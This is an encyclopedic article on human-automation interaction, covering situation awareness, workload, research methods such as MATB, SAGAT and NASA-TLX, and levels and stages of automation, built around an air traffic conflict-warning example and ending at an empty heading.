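# Human-automation interaction: how people control automation, what it tells them and what it does to them

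## What the field studies and where it came from

Human-automation interaction is the study of people who work with machines that do tasks people once did. Examples include a pilot watching an autopilot hold altitude, an operator overseeing a chemical plant from a control room, and a driver at the wheel of a car that steers itself along the motorway. Researchers study how people control these machines and get information from them, and how working with them changes a person's attention, judgement, workload and skill. The subject belongs to human factors (or ergonomics), the science of how people interact with the other parts of a system. Many of the best-known cases in human-automation interaction come from aviation.

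Researchers took a long time to agree on what counts as automation, and they still differ on borderline cases. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) traces an early definition to Warren, who wrote in 1956 of the "replacement of man by machine or use of machines to control machines". In 1991 Billings proposed a definition that many people adopted, a process that controls a function or task without human intervention. This fits an autopilot better than a device that only gives advice. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines the term more broadly. *Automation*, a chapter of its 2003 design standard, applies it to any device or system that independently accomplishes a function a human formerly carried out.

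The word "formerly" causes problems because some automated functions were never done by hand, and because people stop thinking of a job as automation once a machine has done it for long enough. *History and future of human-automation interaction*, by Janssen, Donker and colleagues, gives the example of psychological tests. Putting them on a computer was a busy topic in automation research in the 1970s and 1980s, but today hardly anyone would call an online survey automated. Defining automation as a machine or program that carries out a function a person did or could do covers both cases. The operator is then the person responsible for a task that automation wholly or partly performs, whether an airline captain or someone who has just bought a car.

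### A warning aid for air traffic controllers

One example of automation is an aid that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft are converging. Primary radar picks up echoes from each aircraft, and secondary radar collects replies from the transponders on board, which include altitude. A program combines the two into a track for every aircraft, extends each track forward in a straight line, and checks every pair of aircraft against the required minimum distance. With 20 aircraft on the screen, there are 190 pairs. A person could check any one pair but not all of them every few seconds.

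Suppose, for example, that the minimum distance is 5 nautical miles and the program looks two minutes ahead. Two aircraft at the same altitude fly straight at each other at 480 knots each, so the gap between them shrinks by 16 miles a minute. They will close 32 miles in two minutes and must stay 5 miles apart, so the warning appears when they are 37 miles apart. Because the program extends tracks in straight lines, it also gives a warning when the controller has told one of the pilots to turn but the turn has not yet begun.

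People control this aid by choosing how far ahead it looks, here two minutes, and how much authority it has. A longer look-ahead gives the controller more time to act but also produces more warnings about aircraft that would have missed each other anyway. This aid only warns, but a different design could propose a turn, or transmit the turn to the aircraft unless the controller objects. The FAA's standard forbids automation that removes the user from command, on the grounds that the user is responsible for the task and that automation can fail. It also calls for a way to override the machine, except when a person would not have enough time to decide.

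The field also studies how people get information from automation. With an aid that predicts when aircraft will converge, a warning is easier to interpret than no warning, which could mean that no aircraft are converging or that the radar feed has failed. The FAA therefore wants automation to keep the user informed of its operating mode, intent, function and output, and of any failure or degradation. The agency uses an almost identical aid to explain why people also need to be able to check the inputs. A bad prediction could come from the primary radar, the secondary radar, or the algorithm that combines them.

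The remaining question is how the aid affects the people who use it. After a month of good warnings, does the controller still search the screen for conflicts? Does a warning in the middle of a busy minute help, or does it interrupt something more urgent? If the aid breaks down after two years, can the controller still do the job without it? An engineer cannot answer these questions from the aid's specification, so someone has to watch controllers work with it.

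The answers to these questions depend on one another. Lee and Seppelt's *Human Factors in Automation Design* traces automation problems to changes in the feedback operators get, changes in their tasks, and the operators' own responses, which can make the other changes worse. For instance, someone whose job has shifted from controlling to monitoring is more likely to look away, and then gets even less feedback than the design provides.

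### Situation awareness and mental workload

Researchers rely heavily on two concepts, situation awareness and mental workload, to describe what automation does to an operator. *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) sets out the conventional account of automation's costs and benefits in terms of these two variables and two measures of performance, one in routine conditions and one after a failure.

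Situation awareness means perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. Mica Endsley's 1995 model treats these as three levels. At Level 1, an air traffic controller notices two aircraft, their altitudes and their headings. At Level 2, the controller understands that they are at the same altitude and on converging paths. At Level 3, the controller expects them to come too close in about two minutes. Each level depends on the one before, so a controller who misreads an altitude will probably get the rest wrong too.

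The warning aid supplies a Level 3 conclusion even though the controller may have done none of the work at Levels 1 and 2. That could be enough to prevent a collision, but the controller may still not know which other aircraft are nearby, which matters a great deal for choosing which way to turn. Hancock and colleagues describe an account in which operators lose Level 1 awareness because they check the automation too little, and Level 2 awareness because people remember less about actions they did not generate themselves.

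Mental workload is the demand a task makes on a person's limited capacity to attend and think. It can change even when the number of aircraft on a controller's screen stays the same. Twelve aircraft flying steadily along their routes may demand little, but the same twelve could take the controller's full capacity when a thunderstorm lies across the main route and half the pilots are asking for a way around it. The aid lowers workload when it spares the controller from comparing pairs of aircraft, but raises it when the controller has to stop and work out whether a warning is genuine.

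Too little workload can also cause problems. Gawron describes a continuum drawn in 1987 by Earl Wiener, a psychologist who studied cockpits. It runs from fully manual work, which brings high workload and fatigue, to fully automatic work, which brings boredom, complacency and "erosion of competence". People can also easily mistake low workload for good situation awareness, because both feel comfortable. A controller with nothing to do may have a very poor idea of where the aircraft are.

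### From manual control to decision aids

The history of automation begins at different points depending on the definition. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) starts with James Watt's steam engine and the valves people used to control it, whereas Sheridan, in *Automation*, dates automation to the 1940s and says inexpensive computers boosted it in the 1960s and 1970s. Research on the people involved began around the later date, when psychologists working for the armed forces during the Second World War studied why trained crews misread instruments and reached for the wrong controls. In 1951 one of these psychologists, Paul Fitts, edited a report on air navigation and traffic control that contained a famous list of what people do better and what machines do better.

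Engineers meanwhile built mathematical models of people steering things. They treated the pilot or driver as one component in a feedback loop: the person sees an error (the aircraft is left of its course), moves the control, sees how much error remains, and moves the control again. In a simple version, the person removes error at a rate of K times the error as it stood τ seconds earlier, where τ covers reaction time and any lag in the vehicle:

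de/dt = −K · e(t − τ)

The error dies away only if K times τ is less than π/2, or about 1.57. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, K has to stay below about 5.2 per second. A pilot who corrects more vigorously than that will overshoot, correct the overshoot too late, and swing wider each time. The usual cures that Hancock and colleagues list for aircraft with this tendency include making the controls less sensitive, which lowers K, and reducing the lags, which lowers τ.

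Such models describe a person whose hands are on the controls the whole time. Once an autopilot closes the loop, the equation describes the autopilot, and the pilot has a different role. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, working on remotely operated undersea vehicles, called this role supervisory control, in which a person instructs and monitors a computer that controls the process. The same arrangement was spreading through industrial plants, and by 1981 Jens Rasmussen and William Rouse had edited a book on how people detect and diagnose system failures.

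In aviation, accidents forced researchers to look at how crews work with automation. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) recounts the 1972 crash of a Lockheed L-1011 in the Florida Everglades. The whole crew was busy with a faulty landing-gear indicator light, and nobody noticed that someone had inadvertently switched off the autopilot's altitude hold. The aircraft descended slowly until it hit the swamp. The equation above would not have predicted the crash, since nobody was steering badly.

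Wiener and Renwick Curry took up accidents of this kind in their 1980 paper *Flight-Deck Automation: Promises and Problems*. The FAA was still drawing on the paper 23 years later, for example for its advice that designers should start from the system's explicit goals rather than from a comparison of the automated and manual versions, since an automated system does not have to do a job the way a person did it.

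Early automation mostly took over physical functions. As computers spread through workplaces, designers could also automate parts of judgement, such as diagnosing a fault, ranking options or predicting a conflict between aircraft. The warning aid is of this later kind, because it only informs the controller. From the mid-1980s, some researchers also proposed automation whose share of the task would change with the operator's workload.

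By 2005 the literature was large enough for Sheridan and Raja Parasuraman to survey it in a review titled *Human-Automation Interaction*. The literature covered some kinds of work more than others, and to some extent it still does. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* to find lessons for companies that automate office work. They found that the field typically studies tasks that involve perception and movement, often in emergencies. They think it is an open question how far lessons from emergencies such as plane crashes apply to office work.

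### Automation changes the work

The field's central finding, which opens Sheridan and Parasuraman's review, is that automation does not mean replacing people. Lee and Seppelt argue that automation also transforms the job and introduces new tasks, so it is wrong to assume, as people naturally do, that the person simply keeps the work the machine doesn't take over.

In their example from paper-making, operators moved from the plant floor to control rooms when the plants introduced automation. They had the same process to look after and less of it to do by hand, but many of them had been judging its state from vibrations, sounds and smells that did not reach the control room. They had to relearn how to run the plant, using instruments, and in the worst case the instruments did not show what they needed to diagnose a failure.

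Training can fail to reflect how automation changes a job. Newer radar and collision-avoidance systems plot other ships and let the mariner track more of them, so more of the mariner's job is interpreting which ship has to give way and what the automation is doing. Yet Lee and Seppelt report that 75% of the items on the US Coast Guard's examination for radar operators tested skills that the new equipment had automated.

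Factory injuries provide some cruder evidence. Gawron cites a 1988 comparison of an appliance assembly plant before and after computer automation. Cuts fell by 26.7% and fractures by 39%, while inflammation of the joints rose by 123.6%. These figures come from one plant and lack the underlying counts, so their exact sizes deserve little weight. Swedish accident records from the 1980s suggest that some of the new danger arises when people intervene in a machine's routine work. Among accidents involving machines with a control system, a quarter happened while the operator was correcting a deviation, most commonly by freeing stuck material.

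Operators tend to remain responsible for a task after it is automated. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) cites a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy as showing that an operator cannot forget a task that is fully automated. The paper warns against turning active controllers into passive monitors when society still holds them responsible for the outcome. The air traffic controller with the warning aid is in a mild version of this position, because the aid looks for conflicts but the controller is responsible for any it misses.

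Automation is still worthwhile despite these problems, and it has eliminated a lot of work. Lee and Seppelt also report that a cargo ship or tanker can now sail with as few as 8 to 12 crew, where 40 years earlier it needed 30 to 40. Accident collections are also weak evidence about how often things go wrong, because the people who compile them look for failures. Sheridan and Nadler's 37 cases can show how a crew loses track of an autopilot, but not how often this happens.

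Researchers also dispute what to blame. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, argued that the trouble lies in inappropriate feedback and interaction, not in "overautomation". If he is right, the paper mill needed better instruments in its control room and didn't need to send the operators back to the floor. Sheridan and Nadler largely agree, blaming almost all of their cases on poor design of the human-machine system rather than on random machine failure or human failure. That makes the finding more hopeful than it first sounds, since designers can change what a machine shows. But the subtraction still doesn't work, because someone has to work out what the new job is before designing the display for it.

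### Neighbouring fields

Human-computer interaction overlaps with all this, but its researchers ask somewhat different questions. *Foundation of Affective Computing and Interaction* (2025) defines human-computer interaction as the exchange of information between people and computers to complete a task, and names usability, efficiency and user satisfaction among the things it tries to improve. For the warning aid, a researcher in that field would ask whether the controller can read the warning at a glance and acknowledge it without hitting the wrong key. A researcher in human-automation interaction would ask whether the controller still looks for conflicts when no warning is showing. An aid could do very well on the first test and badly on the second, and it might even do badly because people stop looking when warnings are pleasant and legible.

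Human-robot interaction is about machines with bodies. Its characteristic questions come from sharing a space: whether a person can tell where the robot is about to move, how close it should come, and whether people respond to it as a companion or as a tool. None of these questions applies to the warning aid, but all of them would apply to a robot that towed aircraft around the airport, along with the questions about control, information and effects on the operator.

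Some researchers see little reason to separate the field from its neighbours. *Why human factors science is demonstrably necessary* treats human-computer interaction and human-robot interaction as newer names for a single discipline that studies people and machines. Janssen and colleagues regard human-automation interaction as a more specific form of human-computer interaction. That fits most current systems, but the encyclopedia definition of automation they start from does not require a computer. Pilots flying with purely mechanical autopilots already had to know what the autopilot was doing and when to take over.

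## How researchers test people working with automation

Researchers usually have to give up some control over a study's conditions to make it more realistic. Suppose they want to know whether air traffic controllers still search for conflicts after a month of good warnings. In a laboratory, they can show every participant the same aircraft and make the warning aid fail at the same moment. They can't do that in a working control room, but the controllers there have real aircraft to separate and years of practice at it.

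### From laboratory tasks to accident reports

A standard laboratory task is the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB), a NASA program that puts several simplified cockpit jobs on one computer screen. Comstock and Arnegard (1992), in *The Multi-Attribute Task Battery for Human Operator Workload and Strategic Behavior Research*, describe it window by window:

- **Monitoring.** A green light should stay on, a red light should stay off, and the pointers on four dials should hover around the middle. The participant presses a key when any of these changes. If the participant misses a fault, it disappears after a time limit that the experimenter sets.
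- **Tracking.** A target drifts about, and the participant uses a joystick to keep it inside a dotted rectangle. In automatic mode, which imitates an autopilot, the participant has nothing to do.
- **Communications.** Voice messages arrive over headphones. The participant has to pick out those addressed to "NGT504" and change a radio frequency as instructed.
- **Resource management.** Eight pumps connect six fuel tanks. The participant tries to keep two of the tanks at 2,500 units each while they drain at 800 units a minute, so with the pumps off they would be empty in just over three minutes. Pumps sometimes fail, and many different pumping strategies work. Automation can take over this task too.
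- **Scheduling.** A display shows when tracking and communications will need attention over the next eight minutes.

Every participant gets the same scripted events, and the program records every response. If researchers randomly assign people to different kinds of automation, a large enough difference between the groups is good evidence that the automation caused it. The program has also stayed in use because few research institutions have many trained pilots available and other people can learn the tasks easily, according to Vogl, McCurry and colleagues (2024) in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery*. But mistakes with the simulated fuel tanks endanger nobody, and participants have no colleagues, procedures or long experience to draw on.

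Full-scope simulators reproduce a whole cockpit or control room, with the instruments connected to a running model of the aircraft or plant, so researchers can give licensed operators emergencies that would be too dangerous to stage for real. Sessions can also last as long as a working day. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* (Hinss, Brock and Roy, 2022) describes a study in which professional train drivers worked two simulated eight-hour shifts. Moderately tired drivers took unnecessary actions, such as braking too often, while extremely tired drivers failed to take necessary ones. An hour-long experiment would probably not have revealed this change. However, simulator time is expensive, licensed operators are scarce, and participants expect something to go wrong.

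Researchers who observe people at their workplace can notice things that nobody would have thought to put in a simulator, such as the vibrations and smells that the paper-makers used to judge their process. But an observer can't vary the automation while keeping the rest of the job constant, and could sit in a control room for years without seeing a serious failure. People may also follow procedures more carefully when someone is watching.

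Incident reports cover far more hours of work than any observer could. For example, pilots and controllers in the United States can report problems, including their own mistakes, in confidence to a system that NASA runs. Researchers can learn from these reports what kinds of trouble occur and how it looked to the person involved. They can't use them to measure how often it occurs, because people choose what to report and can't report what they never noticed.

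Accident investigators reconstruct a single event in great detail, with real operators and real consequences. But they know the outcome, which can make a missed warning seem more obvious than it was. Accident records also often lack the data a psychologist needs. In *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) originally planned to use accident reports to work out how often pilots miss unexpected events. In nearly all of the most relevant reports, the pilots had eventually noticed the problem, so the team couldn't calculate a useful miss rate. Without video or eye tracking, it was also very hard to tell from flight data when the pilots had noticed. The team used simulator studies instead.

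### Making the automation fail

In the standard experiment, researchers give participants automation that works reliably, then make it fail and compare their response with that of people working by hand. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published an early example in 1993, using a version of the MATB. Participants handled tracking and fuel themselves while automation did the monitoring, and the researchers counted how many of the automation's failures they caught. After about 20 minutes, participants caught far fewer failures if the automation's reliability had been constant than if it had varied. When monitoring was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently under both conditions. A shorter experiment, or one without the other tasks, would have missed the effect of constant reliability.

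The comparison with manual control is difficult because a person working by hand has no automation to fail. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes an experiment that solved this problem with a simulated robot arm. Participants steered the arm past hazards by hand, steered it with the help of an orange guidance line, or let an autopilot follow the line. After several hours of practice, they were given six trials with correct coordinates and a seventh with wrong ones. In the seventh trial, the autopilot followed a wrong line towards a table, people with guidance saw the same wrong line, and people working by hand received the wrong coordinates directly. Everyone faced the same error, so the researchers could attribute differences in the response to how much the automation was doing. Of the three conditions, the autopilot produced the best performance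 when the coordinates were right and the worst when they were wrong.

The failure came on the last trial because people behave differently once they have seen automation fail. Wickens and colleagues estimated the difference by pooling 25 studies of pilots in reasonably realistic simulators. Pilots missed 48% of unexpected events that came first in an experiment and 29% of those that followed others. The difference came from events outside the window, such as another aircraft on the runway, for which the miss rates were 50% and 23%. For events inside the cockpit, pilots missed 41% either way, which surprised the researchers. More of the first-event studies used a guidance display that tends to hold the pilot's attention inside the cockpit, which may explain part of the difference.

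Each participant can experience only one first failure, so data about first failures are scarce. Suppose eight people use one design of a conflict aid and eight use another. Two people (25%) miss the first failure with one design, and six (75%) miss it with the other. By Fisher's exact test, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 13% of the time if the designs were equally good. Showing each person 20 failures would yield 320 observations, but 304 of them would come from people who already knew that the aid could fail.

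Some researchers accept having few failures to measure. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), participants monitored a system that failed once in a 30-minute session. More of them detected the failure when it came in the first 10 minutes than when it came in the last 10. This was true with a simple task and with several complex tasks, but timing made no difference with a single complex task.

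Other researchers need to test each person repeatedly, because a single response can't show how much that person's responses vary. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* warns that drivers who keep meeting the same few failures may become practised at handling them. The study therefore used failures of widely varying severity, measured by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing. Automation can also deteriorate gradually. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection* reanalyses data from people who inspected smartphone screens for scratches with the help of automation whose reliability fell without warning. It estimates how far reliability has to drop before people have a 50% chance of reporting a failure.

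### Measuring awareness, workload, attention and trust

Researchers can easily record whether someone catches a failure, but not why. To measure situation awareness, they often use Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes the simulation without warning, blanks the displays, and asks questions about the situation. The questions can cover all three of Endsley's levels of situation awareness, and the score is the percentage of correct answers. Wickens reports an experiment that used SAGAT with 48 people with air traffic control experience, and gives the relative altitude of flight SQ 459 as an example of a question.

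Critics object that SAGAT tests memory. A controller who can't recall an altitude but could find it in half a second may be aware enough for the job. Defenders reply that people tend to remember what matters in a situation they understand, and Endsley found in 1995 that freezing the simulation did not measurably affect performance. An alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method, leaves the displays on and times the answers, but the questions add to the participant's workload. Professional crews in realistic exercises often dislike being interrupted by either method.

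Researchers usually measure mental workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland published in 1988. Participants rate the task on six scales from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a high rating means they think they did badly. Participants then see all 15 possible pairs of scales and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. A scale's weight is the number of times they choose it. To get the overall score, researchers multiply each rating by its scale's weight, add the results and divide by 15.

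Here are some invented numbers for a controller who has just spent a busy half-hour with the warning aid:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Temporal demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | 65 | 3 | 195 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Physical demand | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | 1,005 |

The score is 1,005 / 15 = 67. A plain average of the six ratings would be about 53, partly because it would include the low rating for physical demand, which this controller considers irrelevant. Many researchers leave out the weights anyway to save time.

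The main objection to NASA-TLX is that people may be poor judges of their own mental state. Hinss and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer machines that estimate the operator's state over machines that wait for the operator to ask for help. But it is still useful to know how hard the work feels, because people who feel overloaded may start to drop tasks. A more practical problem is that the scales take time to fill in. The MATB pauses while participants do this, but Vogl and colleagues point out that real operations can't stop for a questionnaire. In their version, participants give a single rating from 1 to 10 at regular intervals and have ten seconds to answer, which they call "an admittedly imperfect solution".

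Researchers can also infer workload from a secondary task, such as pressing a button whenever a tone sounds. If people respond more slowly, the main task is probably leaving them less spare capacity. But the tones may disrupt the main task, so researchers can instead use a secondary task that is already part of the job, such as answering the radio.

Physiological sensors can record brain activity and heart rate continuously without interrupting people, but the results are hard to interpret because the heart also beats faster after coffee or a fright. Researchers therefore compare each person's readings with their own resting levels and check one measure against another.

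Eye tracking comes closest to showing whether the controller has stopped searching the screen. People can look straight at something without noticing it, so eye tracking is better evidence of what a controller didn't read than of what they noticed. A controller whose eyes never went near an aircraft's altitude can't have read it.

Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually ask people about it. In 2000 Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a widely used questionnaire with 12 statements about a system, some expressing trust and some distrust, which people rate from 1 to 7. The answers may not match behaviour. A controller might express great trust in a warning system and still check every warning, or distrust it but have no time to check. Most researchers would see this as a reason to record behaviour as well.

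Trust also changes with experience, so the order of conditions in a study matters. In *How Can I Trust You?*, a driving study, every participant completed a low-risk drive before a high-risk one. Trust tends to grow with use, so this order should have raised trust on the second drive. Trust fell instead, which makes it more plausible that the higher risk was responsible.

### Models that predict what an operator will notice

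Experiments on first failures are slow and expensive, so some researchers try to calculate the results. Wickens and colleagues use a model of attention called SEEV, after its four components: salience, effort, expectancy and value. It predicts how likely an operator is to look at each part of the workplace:

P(look) = salience − effort + expectancy + value

The modeller can give each component a different weight. People are more likely to look at a display if it stands out, changes often or matters to an important task, and less likely if it is far from where they are already looking. The model accounted for more than 90% of the variation in where pilots looked in a set of light aircraft studies, and 75% in a Boeing 747 simulator.

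To predict how often people will miss an event, the researchers simulate an eye that moves around the cockpit twice a second, then trigger an event such as a warning light coming on. If the eye doesn't reach it within 7.5 seconds, they count a miss. They run the simulation 1,000 times, so 400 misses would give a predicted miss rate of 40%. To simulate a complete surprise, they set the event's expectancy to zero.

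Wickens and colleagues tested these predictions on six conditions from their pooled pilot data. The correlation between predicted and actual miss rates was 0.73, and every prediction was within 14 percentage points of the actual rate. That is respectable given how much the studies varied, but the test wasn't fully independent. The researchers acknowledge that their only firm basis for the 7.5-second limit was that it best fitted an earlier experiment and the pilot data themselves. They also predicted that a single pilot using a traffic display to keep clear of other aircraft would miss 52% of very surprising events outside the window, and 83% if the pilot was also dealing with an engine failure.

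A similar model of the robot-arm experiment produced a correlation of 0.97 between predicted and actual failures. But the correlation covers only three conditions, and three unrelated points would correlate that strongly, positively or negatively, about one time in six. People also did worse than the model predicted, which Wickens attributes to their looking at the right place without taking in what was there. Such models may be more useful for ranking designs than for forecasting exact miss rates. *Implementing Lumberjacks and Black Swans Into Model-Based Tools to Support Human–Automation Interaction* (2017) describes one such use, a comparison of three designs for a flight management system.

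### Whether results from students hold for experts

Many participants in laboratory experiments are students who learned the task an hour earlier. Experts would probably do better, because they know what normal operation looks like and can put off less urgent work when a problem arises. They may also know when to be suspicious, such as in heavy rain, when radar is less accurate.

Laboratory participants rarely get the chance to learn this last skill, because most experiments make failures occur at random. People can then learn only how often the automation fails, which leaves out much of what an expert knows about a familiar machine. Random failures do suit studies of how people learn about reliability. In one experiment in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, people classified ships with an aid that was right 90% of the time for one group and 60% for the other. After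 40 decisions, the researchers changed its accuracy to 75% for both groups without telling them, to see how people adjusted.

Experience could also make experts more vulnerable. Ten years of correct warnings are a stronger reason to stop checking than an hour of them.

The evidence is fairly clear that experienced people, like students, miss unexpected events. Pilots missed 32% of them on average in the data that Wickens and colleagues pooled. The 48 people with air traffic control experience also did worse when their aid first gave bad advice than when its advice was good. Neither result shows whether a higher degree of automation makes failures harder for experts to handle, as it did in the robot-arm experiment, and researchers disagree about this.

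Small samples make that disagreement hard to resolve, and recruiting even eight licensed operators might take months. Suppose students miss the automation's first failure half the time, and two out of eight experts miss it. That result is only about 2.7 times as likely if the experts' true miss rate is 20% as it is if their rate is 50%, like the students'. This ratio is called a Bayes factor, and by a common convention it must be at least 3 to count as even weak evidence.

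The experts researchers recruit come from a narrow range of jobs. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments in safety-critical fields on automation that shows its workings. More than half concerned military work, and only one nuclear power.

Student experiments are therefore good evidence that a problem can occur and of what causes it, but weak evidence of how large it is among professionals. In their lack of experience, the students may be more like someone using a new car's automation for the first time than like an airline captain. *GenAI as Complete Cognitive Automation for Untrained Users at Population Scale* (2026) asks whether the classic effects of automation apply to the general public, claiming that researchers established them exclusively in trained operators. That claim is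 hard to reconcile with the many experiments on students, unless "trained" includes people with an hour of practice.

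## Types, levels and degrees of automation

An aid that warns an air traffic controller about converging aircraft and an aid that turns the aircraft are both automation, but they would probably affect the controller differently. Researchers therefore need terms for what a machine does and how much authority it has. Designers need the same terms for function allocation, which is deciding which parts of a task go to the person and which to the machine.

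### The Fitts list

The first well-known attempt to compare the abilities of people and machines is the list by Paul Fitts and nine other psychologists in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951). They concluded that people surpassed the machines of the day at detecting faint lights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying great force smoothly, doing routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including computation), and doing many things at once. The report includes measurements to support some of these claims. For instance, the human eye can detect the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night, but disoriented pilots who were looking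 at their instruments took an average of 1.55 seconds to start levelling the aircraft.

A designer who took the list literally would give each function to whichever side performs it better. With the conflict aid, the machine would compare 190 pairs of aircraft every few seconds, because that is routine computation, and the controller would still choose which aircraft to turn, because that takes judgement. But comparing aircraft also gave the controller the situation awareness that good judgement depends on. Fitts and his colleagues saw this problem. A few pages before the list, they wrote that nobody can make intelligent decisions in an emergency without "an adequate understanding of the traffic picture".

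The list has other gaps as a design method. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, collect decades of complaints about it. It leaves out cost, fatigue, motivation and the organisation around the job, and it doesn't cover functions that people and machines do equally well or equally badly. A designer would also need data on how well people perform each function under the new system's conditions. Harold Price, reviewing such methods in 1985, wrote that "such data do not now exist, and they probably never will."

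The comparison also goes out of date. Fitts and his colleagues compared people with "present-day machines" and admitted they could not foresee what engineers would build. By 2011, de Winter and Dodou could name chess, face recognition and lip-reading as activities in which computers outperformed people under certain circumstances.

Nehemiah Jordan raised a more basic objection in 1963. To compare a person with a machine, a designer has to describe what the person does in a machine's terms. But once the designer has described it that precisely, an engineer can in principle build a machine to do it better, so the method tends to remove the person altogether. Fitts had made much the same point a year earlier and called his own attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

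De Winter and Dodou nevertheless defend the list as a scientific theory. They say it describes fairly well which functions people have automated, and more simply than any rival theory. That may be right, but explaining past decisions does not make the list a method for deciding what to automate next. Designers used it as a method anyway. A 1997 review found that it was still the most widely used technique for allocating functions, and *Fitts' List Revisited* (Mol, Prendergast and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a task that a person and a robot do together.

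*The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises the motives behind the list more harshly, arguing that human engineering aimed from the beginning to make people perform as reliably as the machines they were compared to. The 1951 report treats people partly as components, but its foreword warns against relying only on a machine model of human behaviour, and its authors wanted people to have active and interesting work.

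### Ten levels and four stages

The Fitts list does not allow for a function to be shared between human and machine, but the report containing it sketched four possible systems for air traffic control, ranging from fully automatic control to human controllers with better displays and computers. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, divided the range into ten levels. The table paraphrases the version researchers usually cite, which differs slightly from the original.

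| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
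| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

One step on this scale can change what an aircraft does when the controller is too busy to respond. Suppose the conflict aid works out a turn while the controller is dealing with a thunderstorm. At level 5, the aid waits for approval, so the aircraft flies straight on. At level 6, the aid transmits the turn unless the controller vetoes it in time, so the aircraft turns.

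Other steps differ in kind. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the person sees, and levels 7 to 9 in what the person is told afterwards. Averaging the numbers or treating level 8 as twice level 4 therefore makes little sense. Sheridan himself said in 2000 that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected".

The scale also has no obvious place for the original warning aid, which doesn't offer the controller any options. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this by separating four kinds of function, which researchers now usually call stages. Four versions of the aid show the difference:

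- Information acquisition. The aid combines the radar data and dims every aircraft outside the altitudes that concern the controller. If six of the 20 aircraft stay bright, the controller has 15 pairs to compare instead of 190.
- Information analysis. The original aid belongs here, because it works out which pairs will come too close.
- Decision and action selection. The aid proposes a solution, such as turning one of the aircraft 20 degrees to the left.
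- Action implementation. The aid transmits the turn to the cockpit, so that the controller doesn't have to say it over the radio.

Each stage in a system can have a different level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. A controller could choose every turn unaided and leave the transmission entirely to the machine. A program might make the whole diagnosis while a doctor chooses the treatment without help.

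Some designs don't fit into one stage. For example, a display might shade every heading that would lead to a conflict. It analyses the traffic, but it also leaves the controller a set of safe turns to choose from, which is level 2 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, so two researchers could reasonably classify it differently.

Parasuraman and colleagues intended the model to help designers decide what to automate and how far. The designer first picks a stage and a tentative level, then asks how that choice would affect the operator, including their workload, situation awareness and skill. If those effects are acceptable, the designer then considers how reliable the automation is and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. For the conflict aid, a designer might automate the warnings fully but let the aid only propose turns, because a mistaken turn could create a new conflict. The model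 puts these questions in a useful order, but the designer still needs evidence to answer them.

### Ranking systems by degree of automation

Researchers often want to say simply that one system is more automated than another. To do this, they combine stage and level into a single ranking, called the degree of automation, which rests on three postulates:

1. If everything else is equal, a higher level counts as more automation.
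2. If everything else is equal, a later stage counts as more automation.
3. It follows that a system with higher levels and more automated stages has more automation.

Suppose aid A warns of conflicts, aid B also suggests a turn, and aid C also transmits the turn unless the controller objects. Under the postulates, C ranks above B and B above A. The ranking is ordinal, so it doesn't measure how far apart the three are.

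The postulates don't provide a way to rank a system with a higher level of automation at an earlier stage against one with a lower level at a later stage. Suppose aid D finds all conflicts by itself but doesn't help solve them. Aid E doesn't find conflicts, but when the controller selects a pair of aircraft, the aid lists all the turns that would keep them apart. D has a high level of automation at the analysis stage, and E has a low level at the decision stage.

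Scoring the levels doesn't solve this. If a high level gets 2 points and a low level gets 1, and *a* and *d* are the weights for analysis and decision, then D scores 2*a* and E scores *d*. E is therefore more automated only if *d* is more than twice *a*, and nobody has measured these weights. The points are also arbitrary, because "high" and "low" only give the order of the levels.

This gap matters little for research as long as experimenters avoid such comparisons, and none of the 18 experiments in the main pooled analysis of degree of automation made one. Designers can't avoid them as easily, because a team with a fixed budget may well have to choose between better detection and better advice.

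### Objections from theory and from practice

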